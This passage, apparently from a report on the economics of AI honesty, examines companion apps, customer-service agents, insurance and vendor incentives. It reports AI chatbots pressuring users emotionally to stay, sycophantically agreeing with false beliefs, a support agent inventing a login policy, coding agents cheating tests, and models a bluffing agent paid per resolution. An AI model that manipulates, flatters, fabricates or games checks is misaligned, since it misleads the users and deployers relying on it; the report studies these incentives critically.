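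Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, paid extras and advertising. De Freitas and colleagues examined six of them. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed ads, and every app except Flourish, a wellness companion, sold premium features.

A companion chatbot funded by advertising earns a little more from each extra minute of chat. Under a flat subscription, an extra minute only uses computing power, unless it makes the user more likely to renew. Warmth and agreement can increase revenue in both cases. Suppose a man tells his companion that his sister hasn't called because she is jealous of him. Agreeing keeps the conversation pleasant, while suggesting that she may just be busy could end it, and he can easily find another character that takes his side.

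Long conversations don't guarantee a profit. Companion apps lose many of their users over time, even though some have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms. Character.AI, one of the best-known, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court that legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that its business would have been unsustainable even without them.

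In December, the company announced a buyer for its app, brand and models, for over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International (2026), so the price is about $1.50 per account. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Many of the accounts are probably inactive, and the legal trouble must have lowered the price, but an audience of this size was evidently worth far less than investors had expected.

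### What happens when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the vendor a last chance to keep them there. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% of Flourish conversations and 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In very long conversations, the share rose above half.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user. In 200 conversations on each of the six apps, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two people read the replies and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none.

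Some of the clingy behavior may come from the characters rather than from a company's plan to keep users longer. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the audit sampled popular characters at random, and some users may like a possessive one. The audit is also more than a year old, so the rates may have changed.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effects of such replies. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a more neutral goodbye, in a conversation on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

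| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs you by the arm" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

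All five replies kept people longer than a plain goodbye, but the extra time was not a sign of enjoyment. In about three quarters of 250 conversations in which people had replied again, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, as they might to a clingy acquaintance. In a further experiment, the hint of one more thing made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

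The plea to stay contained the most obvious falsehood. It prolonged conversations the least and hurt people's intention to keep using the app almost as much as the most damaging tactic did. But people may have been reacting to the chatbot's neediness rather than its dishonesty. Participants who discussed the first experiment on Reddit called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". The hint did far more than the plea to keep people talking and did not measurably increase their intention to leave.

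These figures allow a rough estimate of whether clinging is profitable. Suppose a user of an ad-funded app chats for an hour a day and says goodbye once, and 10% of users leave for good each month, so the average user stays for 10 months (1 ÷ 0.10). The plea adds 26 seconds a day, or about 0.7% more ad time. If it raised the monthly departure rate from 10% to 10.1%, the average stay would fall by 1%, and the vendor would lose money. The hint adds 82 seconds, or 2.3%, so it is profitable as long as the departure rate stays below about 10.2%. On a flat subscription, the vendor earns nothing from the extra time and loses revenue from any extra departures.

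Pleading with users therefore usually seems to be bad business. A vendor that tracks only the length of conversations wouldn't find this out, because every one of the replies makes them longer. But the estimate assumes that one goodbye has the same effect every day, and the participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. After a year of affectionate conversation, "I need you" might make someone feel guilty enough to stay.

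### Weeks and months of use

Chatbots that agree with users hold their appeal longer than chatbots that cling to them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the person might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do harm.

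People who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral AI. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. But the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real social contacts than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The explanation that best fits the data is that friends and family seemed less understanding by comparison.

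The difference is small, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. They also used GPT-4o with special instructions, not a companion app. Still, users would have trouble tracing this drawback to the product, because someone who finds a friend's advice a little disappointing will probably blame the friend.

In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. Those who picked it were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Cheng and colleagues had compared agreement only with disapproval. These results show that people also prefer agreement to neutrality, at least when the neutral version removes the encouragement ordinary chatbots provide.

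Zhang, Zhao and colleagues followed Character.AI users for longer, surveying 1,182 people and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively tended to keep doing so, and this continued use was linked to slightly lower well-being, mainly because heavy users spent less time with other people in person. But lonely people may turn to chatbots because they already lack company. The researchers adjusted for people's earlier well-being, but they measured chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot use or the reduced time with others came first.

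People whose initial use was one standard deviation more intensive had almost twice the odds of still using the app a year later. Using it mainly for companionship made no measurable difference to those odds. This gives vendors some reason to treat time spent as a sign of future revenue, although enthusiastic users may chat more and stay longer regardless of what the app does to retain them.

Companions don't seem to be unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. The participants had not sought out a companion, so people who do may react more strongly.

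### What users protested about

Companion users do punish vendors, sometimes loudly. In 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for all users. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject", according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Many were distraught, and some described the change as their companion's death.

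The new reply was at least as truthful as the old one and, if anything, involved less pretense. Users were angry because a character they loved had changed overnight and they had lost something they were paying for.

A larger test came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a general model that many people used as a companion, with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

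Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag and used a language model to sort them. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. A post could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave one |
| --- | --- |
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
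| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

None of the categories is about false answers. Some complaints about the quality of answers could be about accuracy, but *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found little sign of this in 1,482 posts from the first week or so. People complained that GPT-5 was less creative, less nuanced and less reliable for complex work, and one wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

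About 27% of the posts Lai read described an emotional bond with GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work. Posts containing words such as "forced" were especially likely to include demands for rights or a say in the decision, though there were only 31 such posts.

The protesters did ask for honesty, but mostly from OpenAI. They accepted a chatbot pretending to love them but objected to the company secretly changing which chatbot they were talking to. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI's response to users and their trust in the company became the most common theme in Wu's collection.

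Users may also have misjudged what they had lost. They called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tests this claim and rejects it in its title. The change in tone or the loss of a familiar personality may have bothered them more than any lack of empathy.

The posts aren't representative of ChatGPT's users, because the hashtag attracted people who wanted the old model back. Wu's sample came from 6,270 accounts, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. In the end, OpenAI could disappoint them with little risk to its business, since most of its customers use ChatGPT for other things. A company that sells only companions would find it much harder to make a change that its most attached users hate.

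### Lawsuits and laws

Until 2024, companion chatbot vendors mostly had to worry about losing customers. Since then, they have also faced pressure from families and governments. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a Florida judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) follows this case and others through the court records.

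The judge also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. On that reasoning, a vendor can reduce its risk by checking ages and adding a way to report problems, without changing the characters' statements. Garcia and several other families settled before a full trial, and their cases ended in October 2026. The terms are not in the court record. By late October, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

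The lawsuits may still have been expensive. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that, in its bankruptcy case, Character.AI's maker blamed its cash shortage on high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Kentucky is also suing the company, alleging that its chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves (Oberoi, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). Oberoi couldn't reproduce this behaviour after the company had added safety measures.

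OpenAI now faces similar cases. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated complaints on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states are suing under consumer-protection law, which often covers deceptive business practices, so their cases could come closer to punishing dishonesty than the families' cases did. No court had ruled on any of the states' cases by late October.

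The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they earn money from users' engagement and how they test for harm to children. The Commission uses such inquiries to gather information and cannot impose a fine through one alone.

California went further with Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

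This penalizes one of the four kinds of dishonesty, pretending to be human. An app can display the notice and still let its chatbot claim to miss the user, agree with a delusion or invent a shared memory. The notice may not change much for adults either. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who knew they were reading an AI's words were just as easily influenced by them.

### Does honesty cost satisfaction or only time?

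Many adult users seem to know exactly what they are talking to. One person mourning GPT-4o wrote "Rest in latent space, my love", using a technical term for how a model represents information internally. A vendor loses little by telling such users that the companion is software, and it doesn't need to end the fiction, just as a novelist doesn't need to keep reminding readers that the hero doesn't exist. Children and people in a mental health crisis may find it harder to tell the fiction from reality.

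Some people also report benefits. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which companions reduced loneliness, largely by making people feel heard. In several of the posts Lai read, the writers credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety or depression. These accounts can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but they are a reason not to treat every warm reply as a trick.

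Not everyone enjoys flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) examined 3,600 posts and their comments on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Many people found the constant praise irritating, and some tested the chatbot by presenting bad ideas as their own. But people dealing with trauma, illness or isolation often wanted affirmation. The researchers searched for posts about flattery, so they can't say how common either view is.

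Whether honesty conflicts with satisfaction therefore depends on the kind of dishonesty. A companion that pleads with users to stay keeps them a few seconds longer but annoys them, so in this case honesty would reduce time spent but not satisfaction. Flourish lets people leave without pleading, but its example doesn't show that an app can earn as much that way.

A vendor that judged its product by renewals instead of minutes of use would have good reason to remove "I exist solely for you", but much less reason to make the chatbot less agreeable, for example by having it suggest to the man with the silent sister that she may just be busy. People like agreement while they are talking, more than half choose it over the alternatives, and any harm to their other relationships is hard to trace to the app.

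## Customer service and contracts that price errors

Airlines, shops and software companies use AI agents to answer customers' questions about refunds, deliveries and accounts. The company chooses the agent and pays the vendor. Customers have no say in that choice, but a customer who acts on an agent's false promise can sometimes make the company pay for it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out claims after travel.

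*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes what followed. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the refund within a week and was still emailing the airline in February. An employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But the airline still refused the refund and offered a C$200 coupon instead.

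Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal called the first argument "a remarkable submission". On the second, it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of the C$650.88 difference in fares plus interest and fees.

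The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may have used prewritten replies, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a language model.

C$812 is a small sum for an airline, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. The case also arose only because Moffatt noticed the error, when Air Canada refused to pay money the chatbot had promised him. If the chatbot had wrongly said that there were no bereavement fares, a customer might have paid full price and never found out, and the airline would have kept the difference. Companies therefore have more reason to fix errors that promise customers money than errors that wrongly deny it to them.

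### Cursor's invented policy

A false refusal can still backfire if customers compare their experiences. In April 2025, the coding tool Cursor began logging some subscribers out when they switched between devices. Those who emailed customer support got a reply from "Sam" saying this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that there was no such policy and that Sam was an AI agent.

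A subscriber posted about it on Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News, and others soon said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, apologised. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that the company refunded the developer who raised the issue and started labelling AI replies to support emails.

There is no public count of the cancellations. Cursor had reached $100 million in annual revenue, so losing even 1,000 subscriptions at, say, $20 a month would have cost it only about 0.2% of its revenue. Some people may also have left because they believed the policy and wanted to work on several machines.

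A bug that appeared on slow connections actually caused the logouts. Subscribers who believed Sam's false explanation had no reason to report a bug, so it could also have delayed the repair. Neither Goldman nor Slashdot names the vendor whose model wrote the email, and the public directed its anger at Cursor.

### How a charge per resolution works

Some vendors of customer-service agents use outcome-based pricing, which means that they charge for a completed result instead of for access or volume of use. Intercom charges $0.99 per conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, sets out the rules, which work like this for a shop that uses Fin:

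1. A customer asks a question, and Fin answers it from the shop's own material.
2. If the customer asks for a person, Fin hands over the conversation and the shop pays nothing.
3. If the customer says thanks, or leaves without asking for more help, the shop owes $0.99.
4. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge.

The shop also pays nothing if Fin replies that it has no answer, or if it asks the customer to clarify and gets no response. The shop does pay for handovers it has built into a procedure. Shops that run Fin on another company's support software pay a base price of $49 a month, which includes 50 resolutions, and Fin counts 24 hours of silence from a customer as a resolution.

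Intercom therefore loses its fee whenever a customer notices a wrong answer and complains, which gives it a direct reason to avoid such errors.

### What counts as resolved

*Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by Stripe, which handles Intercom's payments, says that Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. But under its tariff, Intercom also charges when the customer doesn't reply, which counts as an "assumed resolution". Sher confirms that the business using Fin pays when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over the conversation. With one optional setting, the business also pays when a customer asks for a person, Fin first requests some details, and the customer gives up.

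Customers who believe the answer they received have no reason to write back, even if it is wrong. The case of a Cursor subscriber who accepted Sam's explanation would have counted as resolved under this pricing.

A large share of the bill for automated resolutions may come from conversations in which the person stopped replying. In May 2024, a customer of Intercom's rival Zendesk commented on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024) that in about 60% of their company's "automated resolutions" the person had just left. That is one anonymous comment about one company's data, and many of those people may have got what they needed.

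Zendesk has a safeguard that might help. A language model reads the conversation afterwards, and Zendesk doesn't charge if the model finds that the agent failed to resolve the request, according to the company's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. The model can catch an answer that misses the point, but Sam's email answered the question directly, and a model that has only the text of the conversation can't tell whether a login policy exists. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems can share blind spots.

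### When bluffing pays

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 questions, and its AI agent can answer 700 of them correctly. A cautious agent passes the other 300 to staff, while a bluffing agent invents a convincing answer to each. Of the 300 customers who get invented answers, 120 ask for a person and 180 leave believing what they read.

| | Cautious agent | Bluffing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 700 | 700 |
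| Wrong answers that customers believe | 0 | 180 |
| Conversations passed to staff | 300 | 120 |
| Vendor's income at $0.99 per resolution | $693.00 | $871.20 |

The vendor earns $178.20 more from the bluffing agent. The shop may also benefit at first. If a conversation with staff costs it $6, its total bill is $2,493.00 with the cautious agent and $1,591.20 with the bluffing one. The shop saves $5.01 on each misled customer, so it loses money only if refunds or lost sales later cost it more than that per misled customer on average. One payout like Moffatt's, about US$600, would use up two thirds of the total saving.

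The tariff rewards guessing in the same way as a benchmark that deducts nothing for a wrong answer. A contract could fix this by making the vendor pay a penalty for every wrong answer that the shop discovers. If the agent has no chance of being right, bluffing and admitting ignorance pay the same when:

penalty = fee × (1 − share discovered) ÷ share discovered

With a $0.99 fee, the penalty would need to be about $1.49 if the shop discovered 40% of wrong answers, as in the example. It would need to be $8.91 if the shop discovered 10%, and $98.01 if it discovered 1%. Intercom's rule cancels the fee but adds no penalty.

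None of this shows that Fin bluffs. Intercom wants shops to keep using Fin, and a shop can check its answers far more easily than a hospital or law firm can, because the shop knows its own refund rules. Intercom lets the shop review every conversation it paid for. In the example, 180 of the bluffing agent's 880 paid conversations contain a false answer, so an employee who read 50 at random would find about ten. But a shop that tracks only the share of conversations resolved without staff would rate the bluffing agent higher, at 88% against 70%.

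### Who bears the cost under each kind of pricing

Vendors also sell AI by subscription or charge per unit of text. With per-unit pricing, a longer answer costs more whether or not it is right. The effect of errors on a vendor's income therefore depends on how the vendor charges.

| Pricing | If the customer notices the error and asks again | If nobody notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscription | Vendor earns no more and pays for the extra computing | Vendor's income stays the same |
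| Charge per unit of text | Vendor charges for both attempts | Vendor keeps its payment |
| Outcome-based | Vendor earns the fee only if a later answer settles the matter | Vendor keeps the full fee |

Outcome-based pricing is the only one of these in which a noticed error directly reduces the bill, but the vendor risks only its fee. If Air Canada had been paying Intercom's price, cancelling the charge would have saved it 99 US cents, and it would still have owed Moffatt C$812.02.

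A deployer could recover the rest only if the vendor's contract allowed it, and such contracts frequently limit the vendor's liability, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says these limits push the remaining risk onto deployers, and from them onto consumers. Even the fee may be difficult to recover. Zendesk's listing on the software marketplace of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a price of $1.50 per automated resolution and says that fees are non-refundable except as required by law.

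Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to insure results, as well as produce them, to become more valuable as AI output gets cheaper. A vendor confident in its product could stand out by promising to pay for errors. Suppose it paid a shop $50 for every wrong answer its product gave customers, and the shop found them all. With an error rate of 1%, the promise would cost the vendor 50 cents per answer, which a 99-cent fee could cover. A rival with an error rate of 5% would have to pay $2.50 per answer and couldn't afford to match the offer. But if the shop found only one wrong answer in ten, the rival's cost would fall to 25 cents per answer, and it could make the same promise.

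### Deloitte's refund

Buyers sometimes get money back for AI errors, but the money comes from the company that used the AI. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. CFO Dive reported that the contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

Seven weeks later, a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found many errors in the report. The report cited two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, and gave a real article the wrong title. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025).

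Letters released by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show how it recovered some of its money from Deloitte. Deloitte had told the finance department that its staff used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a senior official at the employment department, objected that Deloitte had never told her department this. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte's staff had described the errors only as badly transcribed references.

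Rishniw demanded the return of the last instalment, A$97,587.11, because the contract made that payment conditional on a report of professional quality and Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. Deloitte returned the money, about 22% of the contract's value. The letters don't name an AI vendor or include a demand for money from one.

The condition on the last instalment gave the department a much simpler claim than Moffatt's, because the department didn't have to prove what harm the errors had done. But it had accepted the report without noticing the invented books. Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings, and the department said the substance of the review stood. As with court filings, a mistake in the analysis would have been much harder to find than an invented source.

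### Insurers that exclude AI errors

A deployer that can't recover its losses from the vendor may hope its insurer will pay. Ordinary business policies have often covered AI losses because they didn't exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are changing this. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American liability policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI.

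The broadest of the three clauses applies to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The last category normally includes defamation, so the clause could affect a claim like the Munich publishers'. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, and companies usually insure against such losses with an errors-and-omissions policy. The insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for those policies in 2025. It applies even when a policyholder fails to spot AI content in someone else's work, so a company in the same position as Deloitte's client could be left without cover.

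CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Approval only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and it isn't yet clear how many policies contain one. Insurance Journal quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, as saying that some insurers may hesitate to add exclusions because they make policies less attractive. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

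An insurance exclusion gives deployers some reason to be careful, because they would pay for any losses themselves. But it applies equally to a company whose agent is wrong 1% of the time and one whose agent is wrong 20% of the time, so it can't reward accuracy with a lower premium.

### Does insurance get cheaper as errors fall?

A few companies sell insurance against AI errors. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists hallucinations among the errors its policy covers. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve describes how Armilla and three others decide what to insure.

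| Seller | Basis for the cover |
| --- | --- |
| Munich Re | An agreed accuracy threshold, with a payout if the model falls below it |
| Armilla | Experience from evaluating more than 500 AI systems |
| AIUC | A certificate for systems that pass thousands of simulated attacks |
| Testudo | Data on lawsuits involving AI |

Munich Re's product comes closest to pricing inaccuracy, because it pays according to the model's measured performance. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the insurer Mosaic began offering AI vendors up to 15 million dollars or euros of this cover in February 2026. CSIS says that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per company.

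AIUC wants safer systems to get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do, according to Fortune (2025). Its auditors try to make an agent hallucinate, leak data or act dangerously. But Proeve has seen no public demonstration that test scores predict how often losses occur and how large they are, which an insurer would need to know before offering a discount. Technology companies can also add AI cover to a standard policy without having the model tested. The insurer sets the premium by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, so a vendor that halved its error rate would pay less only once its claims record improved.

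One obstacle is that a hallucination rate depends on the questions, the evaluator, the model version and what the company uses the model for. The insurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods are not fit for underwriting. Insurers may also prefer not to look closely at AI systems, because an insurer that found a flaw and did nothing could itself face a claim. Proeve's solution is an independent body, like a credit rating agency, that rates AI systems.

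An AI agent that misstates a refund rule can repeat the mistake to everyone who asks until someone corrects it, whereas an employee who makes the same mistake misleads only a few callers. Lyons points out that insurers have little past data for pricing losses that multiply so quickly.

Even an insurer that could predict claims perfectly would charge only for the errors that lead to claims. Suppose a retailer's agent gives 10,000 wrong answers a year, and one in 1,000 leads to a claim of $600. The insurer can expect to pay $6,000 a year. If the retailer halved its errors of every kind, the expected cost would fall to $3,000, and the insurer could lower the premium. If the retailer instead removed 5,000 errors that no customer would have challenged, the insurer would still expect to pay $6,000 and would have no reason to lower the premium.

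## Why the markets differ

The seven markets differ most in who finds an error and in what the vendor loses when that happens. Medicine has three rows in the table because hospitals, doctors and patients use different products.

| Market | Who notices errors | How soon | Who bears the cost | What the vendor loses | Errors that stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat assistants | The user, if the answer is easy to check | At once, or never | The user | Sometimes a subscription | Bad advice that the user agrees with |
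| Search | A few readers, and people the summary defames | Often never | The reader or the person defamed | A few ad clicks, or a lawsuit | Wrong facts that the links don't expose |
| Coding | The programmer, often through a test | Seconds to minutes | The programmer, and later their customers | A subscription, or computing power for another try | Security flaws, and cheating that passes the tests |
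| Law | Opposing lawyers and judges | After the lawyer files the brief | The lawyer who signed it | A subscription, and its reputation if a ruling names it | Misread cases and faulty contract clauses |
| Medicine: hospitals' scan readers | Researchers who run large trials | Up to two years | The patient | Sales to screening programmes | Cancers missed at a single hospital |
| Medicine: doctors' tools | The doctor who reads the draft or answer | Usually within hours | The patient, and sometimes the doctor | A subscription, or about as much in advertising | Missing symptoms |
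| Medicine: chatbots for the public | Hardly anyone | Days later, or never | The patient | Very little | Plausible wrong diagnoses |
| Companions | The user | At once, or never | The user | A subscription or ad income | Agreement with false beliefs |
| Customer service | Customers who don't get money they were promised | Days to weeks | The deployer or the customer | Its fee, such as Intercom's $0.99 | False refusals |

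How much a vendor loses from an error depends little on how much harm the error does. A missed cancer may cost the software company nothing, while a vendor can lose a subscriber over a script that crashes.

### A vendor that checks to keep its customers

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, describe vendors that buy answers from a language model, check them and resell them. A vendor chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking. Effort lowers the error rate, h:

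h = h0 × exp(−βe)

Here h0 is the error rate without checking, and β measures how well checking works. In the paper's numerical example, h0 is 20% and β is 0.7, so an effort of 1 cuts the error rate to 0.20 × exp(−0.7), or about 10%. Effort costs c(e) = e²/8, which is 0.125 for an effort of 1.

Customers can't see the effort and pay the same price either way. The vendor's only reason to check is that a customer who gets a hallucination leaves for good. Skipping the check saves c(e) but raises the chance of losing the customer from h to h0. The vendor therefore checks only if:

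c(e) ≤ δ(h0 − h)V

V is the value of keeping the customer, and δ is how much the vendor values income from the next answer compared with income now (0.95 in the example). V depends on the price p and on k, the fee that the vendor pays for the underlying model:

V = (p − k − c(e)) ÷ (1 − δ(1 − h))

Competition lowers the price until checking for errors is only just worthwhile for the vendor. That price is still above the vendor's costs, because a vendor that made no profit from a customer would lose no money if the customer left, and so would have no financial reason to check.

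Customers differ in how much they gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one. In the example, a high-stakes customer gains 3 or loses 10, while a low-stakes customer gains 1 or loses 1.5. Iyidogan and Ozkes prove that checking increases with the share of high-stakes customers, and they expect more checking, at higher prices, in law and medicine.

Iyidogan and Ozkes write that the error rate falls below 2% at an effort of about 1.97, but their formula gives about 5% (0.20 × exp(−0.7 × 1.97)). The mistake doesn't affect their proof.

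### When customers miss errors

Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that customers see every hallucination. The extension below is not in their paper. It supposes that customers notice only a share q of errors, and that only those errors drive them away. The condition for checking becomes:

c(e) ≤ δq(h0 − h)V, where V = (p − k − c(e)) ÷ (1 − δ(1 − qh))

With the paper's numbers and an effort of 1, the lowest price that sustains checking takes three steps to calculate. If customers notice every error:

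1. The customer must be worth at least V = 0.125 ÷ (0.95 × 0.101) = 1.31.
2. To make the customer worth that much, the vendor needs a profit per answer of 1.31 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.901) = 0.19.
3. Adding the model's fee (0.05) and the cost of checking (0.125) gives a price of 0.36.

The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Noticed share | Value of the customer needed | Profit per answer needed | Lowest price |
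| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.31 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 13.07 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 65.35 | 3.39 | 3.57 |

At this error rate, an answer is worth 0.901 × 3 − 0.099 × 10 = 1.71 to a high-stakes customer and 0.901 × 1 − 0.099 × 1.5 = 0.75 to a low-stakes one. High-stakes customers would buy checked answers if they noticed more than about 5% of errors, and low-stakes customers would if they noticed more than about 14%. If both groups noticed 10%, only high-stakes customers would buy them.

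These percentages depend on invented numbers, especially how often customers come back. A δ of 0.95 fits a customer who would otherwise stay for about 20 answers. For one who would stay for 1,000 answers (a δ of 0.999), the lowest price at a noticed share of 2% drops from 3.57 to 0.36. The lowest price depends roughly on how many errors a customer would notice over the whole relationship, so a low noticed share matters less in a product that people use all day.

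Developers use coding tools constantly and notice most crashes, so vendors have a strong reason to prevent errors that stop code from running. Developers notice a far smaller share of security flaws. Law is similar. Opposing lawyers look for invented cases, so vendors have reason to check that each case exists, but few people would catch a contract clause that fails only after a flood.

In medicine the stakes are high, but people notice only a small share of errors. The theory predicts careful checking if every error is visible, but it may predict none if few are. Note-writing tools for doctors fall somewhere between these two cases, and chatbots for the public do worst, with the smallest share of errors noticed.

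Vendors of free products such as Google's search engine have a further problem because they can't raise the price. Subscribers to general chat products return often, which helps, but they can't check the answers to many of their questions. Users of companion products notice a large share of invented memories but a very small share of the cases where the companion agrees with a false belief. A shop can inspect its customer-service agent's answers, so the share of errors it notices depends largely on how many conversations its staff read.

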